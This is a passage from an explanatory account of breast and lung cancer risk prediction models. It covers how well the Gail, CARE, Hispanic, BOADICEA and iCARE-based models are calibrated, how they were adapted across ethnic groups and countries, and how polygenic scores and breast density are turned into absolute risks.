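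Only BOADICEA was well calibrated from the lowest predicted risks to the highest. The other models generally predicted too few cancers where predicted risk was lowest and too many where it was highest. BOADICEA had some advantages. Li, Milne and colleagues ran it with Australian incidence rates, whereas only American rates were available for BCRAT and BRCAPRO. BOADICEA also made no allowance for deaths from other causes, which raises its predictions a little over 15 years. There were 351 cancers, or about 70 in each fifth of the women, so the E/O in any fifth could be off by more than 20% through chance.

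A larger Australian study found the same fault in the Gail model. *Prospective validation of the NCI Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool* (2018) covered 40,000 women. The overall E/O was 1.09. The predictions showed no clear error for the 90% of women with the lowest predicted risks, but the E/O in the top 10% was 1.65 (1.33 to 2.07).

Recent studies often summarise this kind of error with a calibration slope, the slope of a line fitted to observed risk against predicted risk. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, too low for low-risk women and too high for high-risk ones. BOADICEA's slope is now close to 1. *Incorporating Continuous Mammographic Density Into the BOADICEA Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model* (2025) reports 0.97 for the existing version with all its inputs and 0.98 for an extended one. In the Danish study, Novitski and colleagues compared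 predicted and observed risks in tenths of the cohort and judged the model valid. Breast cancer incidence in that cohort was slightly above the national rate.

Two studies from 2026 show that the sampling problem arises again when models are tested. *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* compares three models in a case-control sample from All of Us, a US research programme. It rightly describes the results as relative assessments, not a test of absolute risk in the population, because the investigators chose the number of cases. *Comparison of NICE criteria with the BOADICEA multifactorial risk model* addresses the problem by weighting its participants back to the population before counting expected and observed cancers, much as the EAGLE analysts weighted their controls.

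### Finding which component is wrong

The predicted rate is the product of three terms: the registry rate for the woman's age, one minus the attributable risk, and her relative risk. An error in each term affects the E/O ratios differently. *Recalibration of the Gail model for predicting invasive breast cancer risk* (Pastor-Barriuso, Ascunce and colleagues, 2013) shows these differences unusually clearly. The study followed 54,649 women in a screening programme in Navarre, in northern Spain, for an average of 7.7 years. The Gail model predicted 1,215 invasive breast cancers and the women had 835, an E/O of 1.46.

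The error grew with age, from 1.13 at ages 50 to 54 to 2.58 at ages 70 to 74. In Navarre, screening stopped at age 69 and recorded incidence fell afterwards, whereas the American rates in the model keep rising. The error also grew with predicted risk, from 1.20 in the lowest fifth of women to 1.81 in the highest. The two trends overlap because older women have higher predicted risks and so tend to fall in the upper fifths.

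Pastor-Barriuso and colleagues then kept Gail's relative risks but replaced the incidence rates, the death rates and the distribution of risk factors among the cases with figures from Navarre. The overall E/O became 1.00, and in every age band it was between 0.99 and 1.04. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the new rates came from the same cohort, although the researchers left out a tenth of the women at a time to limit the circularity. It is more informative that the E/O still rose with predicted risk, with ratios of 0.87, 0.93, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.13 from the lowest fifth to the highest.

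A trend like this, with the total and the age bands correct, suggests that the relative risks are too large. The Navarre data mostly support this. Among women of the same age at first birth, those with one affected relative had 0.9 to 1.7 times the rate of those with none, whereas the ratio in the Gail model is 1.5 to 2.6. The Navarre estimates are imprecise, however, and their ratio was slightly higher than Gail's for women who first gave birth at 30 or later. Comparing the lowest and highest fifths gives a calibration slope of roughly (213 − 138)/(241 − 120), or 0.62. Pastor-Barriuso and colleagues suggest that family history and age at first birth matter more for cancers at younger ages, and 29% of Gail's cases were under 50, compared with 6% of theirs. Errors in the women's answers could also have made the differences smaller. The concordance was 0.54 with both the old and the new rates.

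The same reasoning applies to the other validations:

| Pattern in the E/O ratios | Likeliest fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong by the same factor in all risk groups | Level of the registry rate, or the attributable risk | Endometrial model in most groups of nurses |
| Rises or falls with age | Age pattern of the rates, or of the people they count | Original Gail model in Navarre |
| Changes from one period to the next | Outdated rates | Gail model in PLCO before and after 2003 |
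| Too low at low predicted risk, too high at high | Relative risks too large | Recalibrated Gail model in Navarre |
| Wrong in opposite directions across one factor | Relative risk for that factor | Gail model and family history in nurses |

Sorting women both by absolute risk and by relative risk score can separate the effects of age from those of the relative risks. *Evaluating mammographic density′s contribution to improve a breast cancer risk model* (2025) divides its participants into tenths by each measure.

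When E/O is wrong by the same factor everywhere, researchers can't tell from it alone whether the error is in the registry rate or the attributable risk, because the model multiplies the two. They have to compare the cohort's incidence with the registry's at the same ages, defining both denominators the same way. If the rates differ, the registry rate does not fit the cohort. If they match and the expected total is still wrong, the likely source of error is the attributable risk or the survey behind it, as Shi and colleagues concluded for the older nurses.

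Averaging over many validations removes the information needed for this diagnosis. *Assessment of performance of the Gail model for predicting breast cancer risk* (2018) pooled 29 sets of results and obtained an E/O ratio of 1.16, but almost all the variation between them reflected real differences rather than chance. The pooled ratio would be a poor estimate for Navarre and a worse one for NIH-AARP.

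The diagnosis also requires many observed cancers. Distinguishing an E/O of 1.1 from 1.0 takes about 420 in a single group, so doing it in every fifth of predicted risk would take around 2,100. The tamoxifen trial's placebo arm had about 150 cancers.

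## Breast cancer models for Black, Hispanic and Asian women

Gail's team built their model for white American women, so researchers adapting it for other women have had to decide how much of it to change. Of the three terms the model multiplies, the population rate is the easiest to replace, because cancer registries often publish it separately for each ethnic group. Re-estimating the other two, the attributable risk and the relative risks, takes a new study, usually with hundreds of patients.

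An attributable risk (AR) is right only for a particular set of relative risks and a particular population. When it fits both, (1 − AR) × relative risk averages 1 across the women, so the predicted number of cancers depends only on the population rate. Errors in the relative risks then distribute risk wrongly among the women without changing the predicted total. But if the attributable risk comes from women with more risk factors than the target population, the predictions are too low, as seems to have happened for Black women in the US tool.

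### The CARE model for African American women

The original tool combined registry rates for African American women with relative risks from white women. In *Proposed Revision of the Gail Breast Cancer (BC) Risk Assessment Model*, Newman, Gail and colleagues report that the tool's attributable risk for African American women came from only about 100 patients in the screening programme behind the 1989 model. This attributable risk was above 50%, so the baseline hazard was less than half the registry rate.

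Gail and colleagues published a replacement in *Projecting individualized absolute invasive breast cancer risk in African American women* (2007). They used data from 1,607 African American women with invasive breast cancer and 1,647 African American controls in the Women's Contraceptive and Reproductive Experiences (CARE) Study. The CARE model includes age at first period, breast cancer in a mother or sisters, and previous benign biopsies. It leaves out age at first birth, which did not improve prediction in these women, according to the National Cancer Institute's *More Accurate Method of Estimating Invasive Breast Cancer Risk* (2007).

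The new relative risks for family history and biopsies were lower than the old ones. The tool's code, as Li and colleagues print it, multiplies a Black woman's rate by 1.61 for one affected relative and by 2.59 for two. The attributable risk also fell, to 27% below age 50 and 26% from age 50. Newman and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same study had put it below 20%. The lower relative risks and the lower attributable risk have opposite effects on a woman's predicted risk.

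One example is a 50-year-old Black woman who had her first period at 14 or later, had her first child at 22, and has had no biopsies. The registry rate at her age is 241.5 per 100,000 a year. The table uses this rate for both versions, and an attributable risk of exactly 50% for the earlier one.

| | Earlier version | CARE model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − attributable risk | 0.50 | 0.744 |
| Baseline hazard per 100,000 a year | 121 | 180 |
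| Her rate with no affected relatives | 121 × 1.24 = 150 | 180 × 1.00 = 180 |
| With one | 121 × 2.68 = 324 | 180 × 1.61 = 289 |
| With two or more | 121 × 5.78 = 698 | 180 × 2.59 = 465 |

The CARE model gives higher risks than the Gail model to women with no affected relatives and lower risks to women with a family history. Most women have no affected relatives, so most predictions go up. Adams-Campbell, Makambi and colleagues (2009), in *Breast cancer risk assessments comparing Gail and CARE models in African-American women*, found this pattern in 883 women at a screening programme at Howard University. The mean five-year risk rose from 0.88% with the Gail model to 1.29% with CARE, while the highest individual risk fell from 6.6% to 4.5%.

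The change mattered for access to prevention trials. Between 1999 and 2004, the Study of Tamoxifen and Raloxifene, which compared two preventive drugs, screened 20,278 African American women for eligibility. Gail's team estimated that 30.3% of them would have had a five-year risk of at least 1.66% under the CARE model, compared with 14.5% under the earlier tool, a difference of about 3,200 women. Many of these additional women were probably older and had few risk factors. With the tool's constants, a Black woman of 65 whose first period came at 12 or 13 and who has no other CARE risk factor has a five-year risk of 1.68%. If she had her first child in her early twenties, her risk under the earlier version would have been about 1.2%.

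The team then tested the model on 14,059 African American women aged 50 to 79 in the Women's Health Initiative. It predicted 323 cancers and 350 occurred (E/O 0.92), a difference that could be due to chance. It predicted too few cancers among women who had had a biopsy, most likely because its relative risk for biopsy is too low. After age 50, one biopsy raises a Black woman's predicted rate by only 7%, compared with 27% for a white woman.

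The CARE model also ranked women's risk less accurately than the earlier tool, and later evidence on its calibration is mixed. *Validation of Breast Cancer Risk Models by Race/Ethnicity* cites a study of 725 cases and 725 controls from the Black Women's Health Study, a large American cohort, in which the updated tool still significantly underestimated risk. Researchers have since built a new model from three case-control studies with 3,468 Black patients and 3,578 controls, again combined with registry rates. ONS Voice reports that the new model predicted risk in 51,798 members of the Black Women's Health Study about as accurately as existing models do for white women. That standard is modest, and *Addition of polygenic risk score to a risk calculator* puts the new model's AUC at 0.577 among women of the same age.

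### The Hispanic model and its two incidence rates

For Hispanic women, the earlier tool changed only the incidence and death rates, keeping white women's relative risks and attributable risk of 42%. In *Evaluating breast cancer risk projections for Hispanic women*, Banegas, Gail and colleagues found an E/O of 0.85, which improved to 0.93 when they replaced the tool's 1990–1996 incidence rates with newer ones.

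A single rate for all Hispanic women still combines groups with quite different risks. *Projecting Individualized Absolute Invasive Breast Cancer Risk in US Hispanic Women* (2016) describes a model that treats US-born and foreign-born women separately throughout. The relative and attributable risks came from a San Francisco Bay Area study with 533 cases and 464 controls among US-born women, and 553 cases and 947 controls among foreign-born women. The incidence rates came from registries whose data could be separated by birthplace.

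The relative risks also differed. A family history multiplied the rate by 2.48 in foreign-born women but by only 1.18 in US-born women, and the interval for US-born women included no effect. Age at first period improved the model only for foreign-born women. Applying Bruzzi's formula to the published counts, and treating the factors as independent, gives an attributable risk of roughly 23% for US-born women and 56% for foreign-born women.

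At age 50, a US-born woman at the lowest level of every risk factor has a five-year risk of 0.89%, nearly three times the 0.32% for a foreign-born woman at the lowest level. The gap is smaller for women with average risk factors, whose risks are about 1.2% if US-born and 0.7% if foreign-born. Combining the foreign-born women's incidence and relative risks with the US-born women's attributable risk would overstate every foreign-born woman's risk by about 75%.

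The study reports that the new model gave lower risks than the existing tool for US-born women and higher risks for foreign-born women, but an example from its own risk tables shows the opposite. For a 50-year-old who had her first child at 25 and has no other risk factors, the existing tool gives a risk of 0.70% wherever she was born. The new model gives 1.1% if she was born in the United States and 0.5% if she was born abroad. The reported comparison may have used women with a different mix of risk factors or a different version of the tool.

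In the Women's Health Initiative, the model had an E/O of 0.93 (0.71 to 1.23) and an AUC of 0.56 for US-born women, and an E/O of 1.52 (0.93 to 2.44) and an AUC of 0.63 for foreign-born women. The widths of the E/O intervals imply only about 50 cancers in the first group and 17 in the second, so the apparent overestimate for foreign-born women could easily be due to chance.

### Singapore, Korea and China: replacing the rates or everything

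Singapore's breast screening programme provides the cleanest test of replacing the incidence rates alone. Gao and colleagues applied the unmodified Gail model to 28,883 participants. It predicted 402 invasive cancers over five years, but 241 occurred, an E/O of 1.67. When they substituted Singapore's incidence and death rates for each ethnic group and kept the American relative and attributable risks, the prediction fell to 242 and the E/O to 1.00 (0.88 to 1.14).

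Two errors probably cancelled, so this does not prove that only the rates need changing. Singapore's rates are nearly flat between ages 50 and 69, at about 195 per 100,000 a year. Applying them directly to 28,883 women for five years gives about 280 cancers. The model predicted fewer because the American attributable risk implies that the average woman has more than 1.7 times the baseline hazard, while the risk factors recorded in this programme imply only about 1.5 times. The women also had fewer cancers than the registry rates implied, perhaps because Gao and colleagues included only those who had stayed free of cancer for three years after a clear mammogram. An attributable risk calculated for Singapore could therefore have made the predicted total less accurate.

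Re-estimating the relative risks brought little improvement. A three-factor model fitted to local cases and controls also had an E/O of 1.00, with a concordance of 0.60. Adding body mass index and number of children raised the E/O to 1.20. Extra risk factors should not change the expected number of cases if the attributable risk changes to match, so the attributable risk for the larger model probably did not fit the cohort.

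Chay, Ong and colleagues (2012), in *Validation of the Gail model for predicting individual breast cancer risk*, studied women from the same programme but counted cancers from the day of the mammogram. Screening had just removed the cancers it could detect, so few appeared at first, and the unchanged Gail model had an E/O of 2.51 over five years and 1.85 over ten. They also tried a version for Asian Americans, which uses relative risks from 597 cases and 966 controls and separate US registry rates for several Asian groups. Its E/O was 1.43 over five years and 0.99 over ten, but the ten-year figure is close to 1 because the model predicted too many cancers in the first five years and too few in the next five. Subtracting the first five years from the ten-year totals leaves 199 expected cancers and 265 observed, an E/O of 0.75.

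Local rates can also come from the wrong years. In *Will Absolute Risk Estimation for Time to Next Screen Work*, Ho, Lim and colleagues (2023) applied Singapore's incidence rates for 2013 to 2017 to women who had joined the programme in the 1990s. Incidence had been rising for decades, and the model overestimated these women's risk at every horizon, with an E/O of 2.57 over two years and 1.17 up to age 80. The AUC stayed between 0.58 and 0.63 across all the combinations of American and Singaporean figures they tried.

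In Korea, using local rates was clearly not enough for the Gail model to rank women by risk. Park, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Korean Risk Assessment Model for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, gave the model Korean incidence and death rates and applied it to 3,789 patients and 3,789 controls of similar ages. The average predicted five-year risk was very slightly lower for the patients (0.442%) than for the controls (0.450%). There is some doubt about the comparison because the baseline risk in this version kept rising until age 80 to 85, whereas it should have followed Korean incidence, which peaks before 50.

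A model with Korean relative risks gave patients a higher average risk than controls (0.48% against 0.40%), but the relative risks had been estimated from the same women. In two separate cohorts, its E/O was 0.97 and 0.96, based on only 29 and 36 cancers, and its AUC was 0.61 and 0.89. An AUC of 0.89 is difficult to believe for a questionnaire model whose AUC was 0.63 to 0.65 in the data used to build it.

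In a much larger study from China, *Development and external validation of a breast cancer absolute risk prediction model*, Han, Lv and colleagues (2021) estimated relative risks in a cohort of 300,824 women, of whom 2,287 developed breast cancer, and combined them with national incidence rates for urban and rural areas. The E/O was 1.01 within the cohort and 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99) among 73,203 women in Shanghai.

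| Study | Parts re-estimated | E/O | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Singapore | None | 1.67 | |
| | Incidence and death rates | 1.00 | |
| | Relative risks too, three factors | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| | Relative risks too, more factors | 1.20 | |
| Park and colleagues, Korea | All | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.61, 0.89 |
| Han and colleagues, China | All | 1.01, 0.94 | 0.63, 0.59 |

(The Chinese AUCs exclude the effects of age and of living in a town or the country.)

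Han and colleagues also found that the relative risks were similar in urban and rural areas, so they used one set for both. The attributable risk was higher in urban areas, at about 75% compared with 64% in rural areas, because urban women had fewer children, earlier first periods and higher body weight. Incidence in 2015 was 54.3 per 100,000 in urban areas and 34.5 in rural areas, a difference of 57%. Multiplying each by one minus its attributable risk gives about 13.6 and 12.4, a difference of only 9%. This comparison is rough because the two populations differ in age, but it suggests that the model's risk factors account for most of the gap.

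The incidence rate therefore has to come from the target population and from the right years. The attributable risk has to change whenever the relative risks or the frequency of the risk factors change. Relative risks transferred between Chinese cities and villages, but the American and Korean results show that this can't be assumed.

### The argument over race-specific incidence

If a group is not given its own incidence rate, its members get the wrong risk on average. In the tool's data, the rate at ages 60 to 64 is 335 per 100,000 a year for white women, 310 for Black women and 215 for Hispanic women. Using the white rate for a Hispanic woman would overstate her risk by 56%. In a test of the IBIS model on 90,967 women followed for a median of 19 years, summarised by Physician's Weekly, the ratio of expected to observed cases (E/O) was 1.05 overall but 1.33 for Hispanic women. By contrast,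 the original Gail model underestimated risk for Black women, and *Social factors matter in cancer risk and survivorship* argues that this prevented discussions with their doctors about joining tamoxifen trials.

Critics reply that race is a crude proxy for the causes of the differences. *Variability in Cancer Risk and Outcomes Within US Latinos* reports that Puerto Rican and Cuban women in Florida have higher breast cancer rates than women from Mexico and other Latin American countries. Among foreign-born women in California, risk rises with time lived in the United States. Latinas with more Indigenous American ancestry have a lower risk, even after adjustment for most established risk factors. Of these differences, the Hispanic model accounts only for birthplace. Its data came mostly from Californian women of Mexican and Central American descent, and Matthew Banegas, who led the work, said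 in The Lund Report's *New model will help health care providers more accurately assess breast cancer* that the model would be most accurate for them.

This is a good reason to measure more about each woman, but a weak reason to simply remove race from the calculator. Without race, the tool would need one average rate for everybody, which would mostly reflect the largest group. The Chinese results suggest that a better approach is to include the factors that make incidence differ between groups. The groups' baseline hazards then converge, and the group label matters less. The Gail model has too few factors for this.

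Recorded incidence also depends on how much screening is done. Chay and colleagues note that about 70% of American women over 39 had had a mammogram within two years, compared with 41% of Singaporean women aged 50 to 69. A group with less access to screening may therefore have a lower registry rate, and a model using that rate would make its members appear to need prevention less. Neither separate rates nor a common rate can correct for this.

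Small samples are another common objection. In *A 5-minute test can estimate your odds of developing breast cancer* (Leake, 2024), the epidemiologist Robin Hines contrasts 280,000 white women with just over 3,000 in a smaller group. The 280,000 figure covers the whole screening programme, but Gail's relative risks came from about 6,000 of those women, roughly twice the 3,250 or so in the CARE study. Sample size is a more serious problem for the Asian American model, which divides 1,563 women among several ethnic groups. Registry rates for small groups are also erratic. In Singapore, the rate for Malay women falls from 209 per 100,000 at ages 60 to 64 to 132 at 65 to 69, then rises to 199 at 70 to 74. Where the evidence allows, researchers can share relative risks between groups, as Han and colleagues did, and smooth the rates across ages.

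Women of mixed ancestry have no suitable option. Leake, whose father is Black and whose mother is white, could select only one race in the tool. Choosing "African American" gave a lifetime risk of 9.8%, and choosing "White" gave 12.4%. A doctor could quote both figures as a rough range, but the true risk may lie outside it. According to the National Cancer Institute (2017) software guide, the software uses white women's incidence, death rates and relative risks for women who select "Unknown" and for Native American women.

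The National Cancer Institute now says the tool has been validated for US women who identify as White, Black or African American, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander. It warns that estimates for American Indian and Alaska Native women may be inaccurate, and that the tool may underestimate risk for Black women with previous biopsies and for Hispanic women born abroad. The last warning is puzzling because the Hispanic model's own test suggested that it overestimates risk for foreign-born women.

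## Polygenic scores and breast density: absolute risk assembled from many sources

Gail's team measured all four of their risk factors in the same women. Newer breast cancer models add many more, including hundreds of genetic variants and breast density on a mammogram, and few studies have recorded them all. Researchers therefore take each relative risk from a study that estimated it well. To combine these relative risks with an incidence rate, they also need to know how often the factors occur together in the population.

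### Why a percentile is not a risk

At many positions in the genome, one version of the DNA is slightly more common among people with a given disease. Everyone carries zero, one or two copies of it. Geneticists find these variants with genome-wide association studies, which are mostly very large case-control studies that compare hundreds of thousands of positions. A polygenic score adds up one person's variants:

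score = Σ βᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the number of copies of variant i, and βᵢ is the logarithm of its odds ratio per copy. A variant with an odds ratio of 1.1 adds 0.095 to the score for each copy.

Mavaddat, Michailidou and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic Risk Scores for Prediction of Breast Cancer and Breast Cancer Subtypes*, built a score of 313 variants using data from 94,075 cases and 75,017 controls. In ten prospective studies, each standard deviation of the score multiplied the odds of breast cancer by 1.61, and the AUC was 0.63, higher than that of most questionnaire models among women of similar ages. In *Evaluating the performance of the Breast and Ovarian Analysis of Disease Incidence*, a test on 217,885 British women, the score alone had an AUC of 0.65, and adding family history, questionnaire factors and rare harmful variants raised it only to 0.66.

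The score has the slopes of a logistic model but no intercept, so it gives no absolute risk. Laboratories can report it as a percentile, but a percentile only ranks a woman within a group, so it depends on which group is chosen. *Combining rare and common genetic variants improves population risk stratification* found that the median score differed between genetic ancestry groups, so the researchers ranked each participant within her own group.

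Even a correct percentile can correspond to very different risks. Mavaddat and colleagues estimated a lifetime risk of 32.6% for women of European ancestry in the top 1% of their score. *Prediction of breast cancer risk based on common genetic variants* gives 10.06% for Shanghai women in the top 1% of a score with fewer variants. The Shanghai figure is lower partly because breast cancer is less common there and partly because that score is less able to separate high-risk women from low-risk women.

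### iCARE and the reference sample

Pal Choudhury, Maas and colleagues (2020), in *iCARE*, describe software that combines these separate pieces of information. The user supplies:

- the logarithm of the relative risk for each factor
- the population's incidence rate at each age
- optionally, the death rate from other causes
- a reference sample, meaning a list of people whose risk factors represent the population's

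Each can come from a different source. The software then uses the same absolute-risk integral as the Gail model but finds the baseline hazard differently:

baseline hazard at age t = population rate at age t / average relative risk among people still at risk at age t

The average relative risk has to be calculated among people still at risk, because those with high relative risks tend to fall ill earlier and leave the group. The software first calculates a baseline hazard from the whole reference sample. It uses this to estimate who would still be free of the disease at each age, recalculates the average, and repeats the process. For breast cancer the adjustment is small. With a score like Mavaddat and colleagues', the average relative risk falls by about 3% by the age at which roughly one woman in eight has had the disease.

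Bruzzi's formula, which Gail's team used, averages 1/r over the cases, whereas iCARE averages r over the population. The two methods give the same baseline hazard if the cases and the reference sample are both representative. With iCARE, researchers can adapt a model to a new country using a health survey and a cancer registry, without recruiting patients there. But an unsuitable survey shifts every prediction, as may have happened when Shi and colleagues' endometrial cancer model predicted only 55% of the cancers in the older nurses.

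The reference sample also has to show which factors occur in the same people. Suppose two factors each double the rate and each affects 20% of women. The average relative risk is 1.44 if the factors are independent, but 1.60 if the same women have both. Assuming independence in the second case would make every prediction 11% too high.

Health surveys rarely include the genetic variants a risk model needs, so iCARE simulates them. It draws each person's genotype from the published frequency of each variant, treating the variants as independent of one another and of all other risk factors except family history. If someone has an affected parent, sibling or child, it makes the versions that raise risk more likely.

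When a woman's data are incomplete, the software finds people in the reference sample whose risk is similar to hers based on the factors she reported. It fills in her missing values from theirs several times and averages the resulting risks.

### From the 99th percentile to a ten-year risk

The 313-variant score has an odds ratio close to 1.6 per standard deviation. Polygenic scores approximately follow a normal distribution, in which the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. With an odds ratio of 1.6, a woman at that percentile has 1.6^2.33, or about 3, times the rate of a woman with an average score.

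The population's rate is higher than the rate of a woman with an average score, because high scores raise the rate by more than low scores reduce it. One standard deviation above the mean the relative risk is 1.6, and one below it is 0.625, which average 1.11. Over the whole normal distribution, the average relative risk is

e^(0.47²/2) ≈ 1.12

A woman at the 99th percentile has about 2.7 times the average rate (2.98 / 1.12). Skipping the division by 1.12 would make every woman's predicted rate 12% too high.

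Bruzzi's method gives the same correction. The scores of women with breast cancer are also normally distributed, but their mean is 0.47 standard deviations higher. Averaging 1/r over these women gives e^(−0.47²/2), or 0.90, which is 1/1.12.

The last input is the population's ten-year risk of diagnosis, which is 2.40% for 50-year-old women at 2015–2017 rates, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Risk in American Women*. Converting this risk to a cumulative rate, multiplying by 2.7 and converting back gives a ten-year risk of 6.3%. The table repeats the calculation for other ages and percentiles.

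| Age | Average ten-year risk | 1st percentile | 50th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.55% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 50 | 2.40% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| 60 | 3.54% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 9.2% |

A 40-year-old at the 99th percentile has only slightly higher risk than a 60-year-old at the median. The table assumes that the score works equally well at every age and in every group of American women, although Mavaddat and colleagues developed theirs in women of European ancestry.

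The result also depends heavily on the odds ratio. *Generalizability of Polygenic Risk Scores for Breast Cancer* tested the same 313 variants in 3,960 patients and 29,634 controls of European ancestry from American medical centres. After adjustment for family history and other factors, the odds ratio was 1.36 per standard deviation. With that odds ratio, the 50-year-old at the 99th percentile has a ten-year risk of 4.6% instead of 6.3%.

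Velasco Parra, Cardona and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of an integrated risk assessment test*, did a similar conversion for Colombia. Of the 1,997 women in their case-control study, 25.5% had breast cancer, which does not reflect how common the disease is there. They therefore collected incidence data for Medellín, Bogotá, Cali and Barranquilla, and scaled the risks so that the average at each age matched the local rate. Their AUC of 0.72 for the score adjusted for family history is harder to interpret, because they describe the cases as aged 40 to 65 and the controls as over 65, and their model included age.

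### Adding breast density

On a mammogram, glandular and connective tissue looks white and fat looks dark. Breasts that look mostly white are called dense, and women with dense breasts have a higher risk of breast cancer. *Evaluating mammographic density′s contribution to improve a breast cancer risk model* added density, in four categories, to an iCARE model that already included the 313-variant score and questionnaire data.

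The model's relative risks came from published studies. For American women, the incidence rates came from the SEER registries for 2008 to 2012, and the death rates from national mortality data. Most of the questionnaire factors in the reference sample came from a national health survey. That survey had no mammograms or genotypes, so the researchers simulated both, basing breast density on the records of 144,037 women at American screening centres.

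The researchers tested the model on 1,468 women who developed breast cancer and 19,104 who did not, all of European ancestry, from the two Nurses' Health Studies, a Mayo Clinic cohort and the Swedish KARMA screening cohort. Only some members of each cohort had both genetic and density data, so they weighted each woman by the inverse of her estimated probability of selection.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
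|---|---|---|
| AUC without density | 0.656 | 0.655 |
| AUC with density | 0.670 | 0.661 |

The gains are small compared with the confidence intervals, which extend at least 1.7 percentage points either way.

The full model was generally well calibrated for women under 50. For older women, the E/O was 0.87 in both the original Nurses' Health Study (0.78 to 0.98) and KARMA (0.80 to 0.94). One possible reason is that the study counted in situ cancers as well as invasive ones, which would lower the ratio if the registry rates covered only invasive disease. That would not explain the underprediction in the tenth of women with the lowest predicted risk, for whom the E/O was 0.51 in KARMA, 0.41 in the Nurses' Health Study and 0.28 in the Mayo cohort. These women had between two and four times as many cancers as predicted, although the intervals are wide.

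The researchers also projected how many women in the general population would cross a risk threshold. American guidelines recommend considering preventive drugs at a five-year risk of 3%, above the 1.67% at which tamoxifen was first approved.

| Women aged 50 to 70 | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| At or above 3% with the full model | 18.4% | 10.3% |
| Share of future cancers among them | 42.4% | 29.4% |
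| Moved above 3% by adding density | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| Moved below 3% by adding density | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Extra share of future cancers above 3% | 2.8% | 4.4% |

In the United States, adding breast density reclassifies 7.9% of women but hardly changes the number above the threshold. More cancers are expected among the women who move above the threshold than among those who move below it, so the reclassification is an improvement.

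However, these figures are the model's projections. The researchers did not follow the reclassified women to see who developed cancer. If low-risk women get more cancers than the model predicts, as they did in the validation cohorts, the group above 3% will contain a smaller share of the cancers than in the table.

### BOADICEA in women under 50

The BOADICEA model also constrains its average prediction to match the population's incidence, and it combines the 313-variant score with a detailed family history. *Comparison of NICE criteria with the BOADICEA multifactorial risk model* tested it on 1,258 British women aged 20 to 50 from the Generations Study, which recruited its cohort between 2004 and 2011. Within ten years, 392 of the women developed breast cancer. The proportion is this high (31%) because the researchers needed genetic data, and the Generations Study had genotyped its participants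 using a case-control design.

They weighted the sample in two steps. First, they grouped the women by age and by year of diagnosis, with a separate category for women without cancer, and weighted each woman by the inverse of her group's sampling fraction. This made the sample represent the white members of the cohort who had given blood.

They then adjusted the weights to match the UK population's age distribution and the share of women with a family history of breast cancer, scaling them to fit one and then the other repeatedly until both fit. The study's other results imply that about 1.6% of the weighted sample developed breast cancer, compared with 31% of the unweighted sample.

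The four versions of the model, with and without the genetic score and with and without information on unaffected relatives, had E/O ratios of 0.78 to 0.85. The version with both had a ratio of 0.81 (0.68 to 0.96). The weighting corrects for age and family history, but the observed cancers still come from the cohort, so the low ratios could be due to either the model or the cohort. If volunteers have more breast cancer than other British women of the same age and family history, perhaps because they have children later, the model would appear to underpredict even if it were accurate for British women overall.

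The definition of a case may matter more. Of the 392 cancers, 54 were in situ. If BOADICEA's incidence rates cover only invasive cancer, leaving out the in situ cases would raise the ratios to roughly 0.90 to 0.99. In the much larger British test mentioned earlier, which covered women aged 40 to 70, the same version of BOADICEA had an E/O of 0.99.

The AUCs were 0.74 to 0.76, compared with 0.66 in that larger test. Age probably explains most of the difference, as it did among the Danish blood donors. In the weighted sample, the average age was 41 for women who developed cancer and 34.5 overall.

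The study's main purpose was to compare BOADICEA with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) family history rules, which English family doctors use to refer women to specialists. The NICE rules would refer 1.4% of women under 50, and these women would develop 4.4% of the cancers that occur over ten years. The full BOADICEA model would refer 26.5% of women, who would develop 34.8% of the cancers.

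This is a surprisingly poor result for a model with an AUC of 0.76, since referring 26.5% of women at random would include 26.5% of the cancers. The likely reason is that nearly all the referred women qualified through a lifetime risk of at least 17%. A woman of 25 can easily reach that threshold because she has many years ahead of her, but she is unlikely to get breast cancer by 35.

### Taiwan's lung cancer rates for women across East Asia

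Lung cancer is unusually common among East Asian women who have never smoked. In *Stratifying Lung Adenocarcinoma Risk with Multi-ancestry Polygenic Risk Scores*, Blechter, Wang and colleagues (2025) built polygenic scores for adenocarcinoma, the main type of lung cancer in never-smokers. The best score had an odds ratio of 1.71 per standard deviation and an AUC of 0.64 in women from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Japan.

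To estimate absolute risks, they entered this score into iCARE with Taiwan's incidence and death rates. They chose Taiwan because about a quarter of the women were from there, most people in Taiwan, as in mainland China, are Han Chinese, and Taiwan had rates specifically for never-smokers. Rates that included smokers would have been much too high.

For a 50-year-old never-smoker, the ten-year risk averaged 0.42%, ranging from 0.13% in the lowest 5% of scores to 1.11% in the highest. The risk between ages 30 and 80 was 0.78% in the lowest group and 6.69% in the highest.

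Applying these figures to all six places assumes that never-smoking women have the same lung cancer rates in Seoul or Tokyo as in Taipei. Blechter and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Taiwanese data is a limitation. If a country's rates were half of Taiwan's, the ten-year risk for a woman in the top group would be about 0.55% instead of 1.11%.

Women in the top 5% reach the average 50-year-old's risk at 41. This age would be the same in a country with half the incidence at every age, because both risks would halve. But it depends on how steeply incidence rises with age, which could also differ between countries.

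The odds ratio may not transfer either. In the China Kadoorie Biobank, a large population cohort, no score had a ratio above 1.25 per standard deviation in women. Blechter and colleagues suggest this is because the cohort had few cases and could not separate adenocarcinoma from other lung cancers. If 1.25 were nevertheless right for adenocarcinoma, the top group's ten-year risk would be about 0.65% even with Taiwan's rates.

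### Do the factors multiply?

All these iCARE models multiply relative risks. If a high polygenic score triples the rate and dense breasts double it, a woman with both has six times the baseline rate under the model. The effects might instead add, making her rate four times the baseline, or combine in some other way.

There is good evidence that the effects of variants within a score multiply. *Prediction of Breast Cancer Risk Based on Profiling With Common Genetic Variants* compared women in the top 1% of a 77-variant score with women in the middle fifth. Multiplying the variants' effects predicts an odds ratio of about 3.3, and the observed ratio was 3.36. This does not show that the score's effect multiplies with those of breast density or family history.

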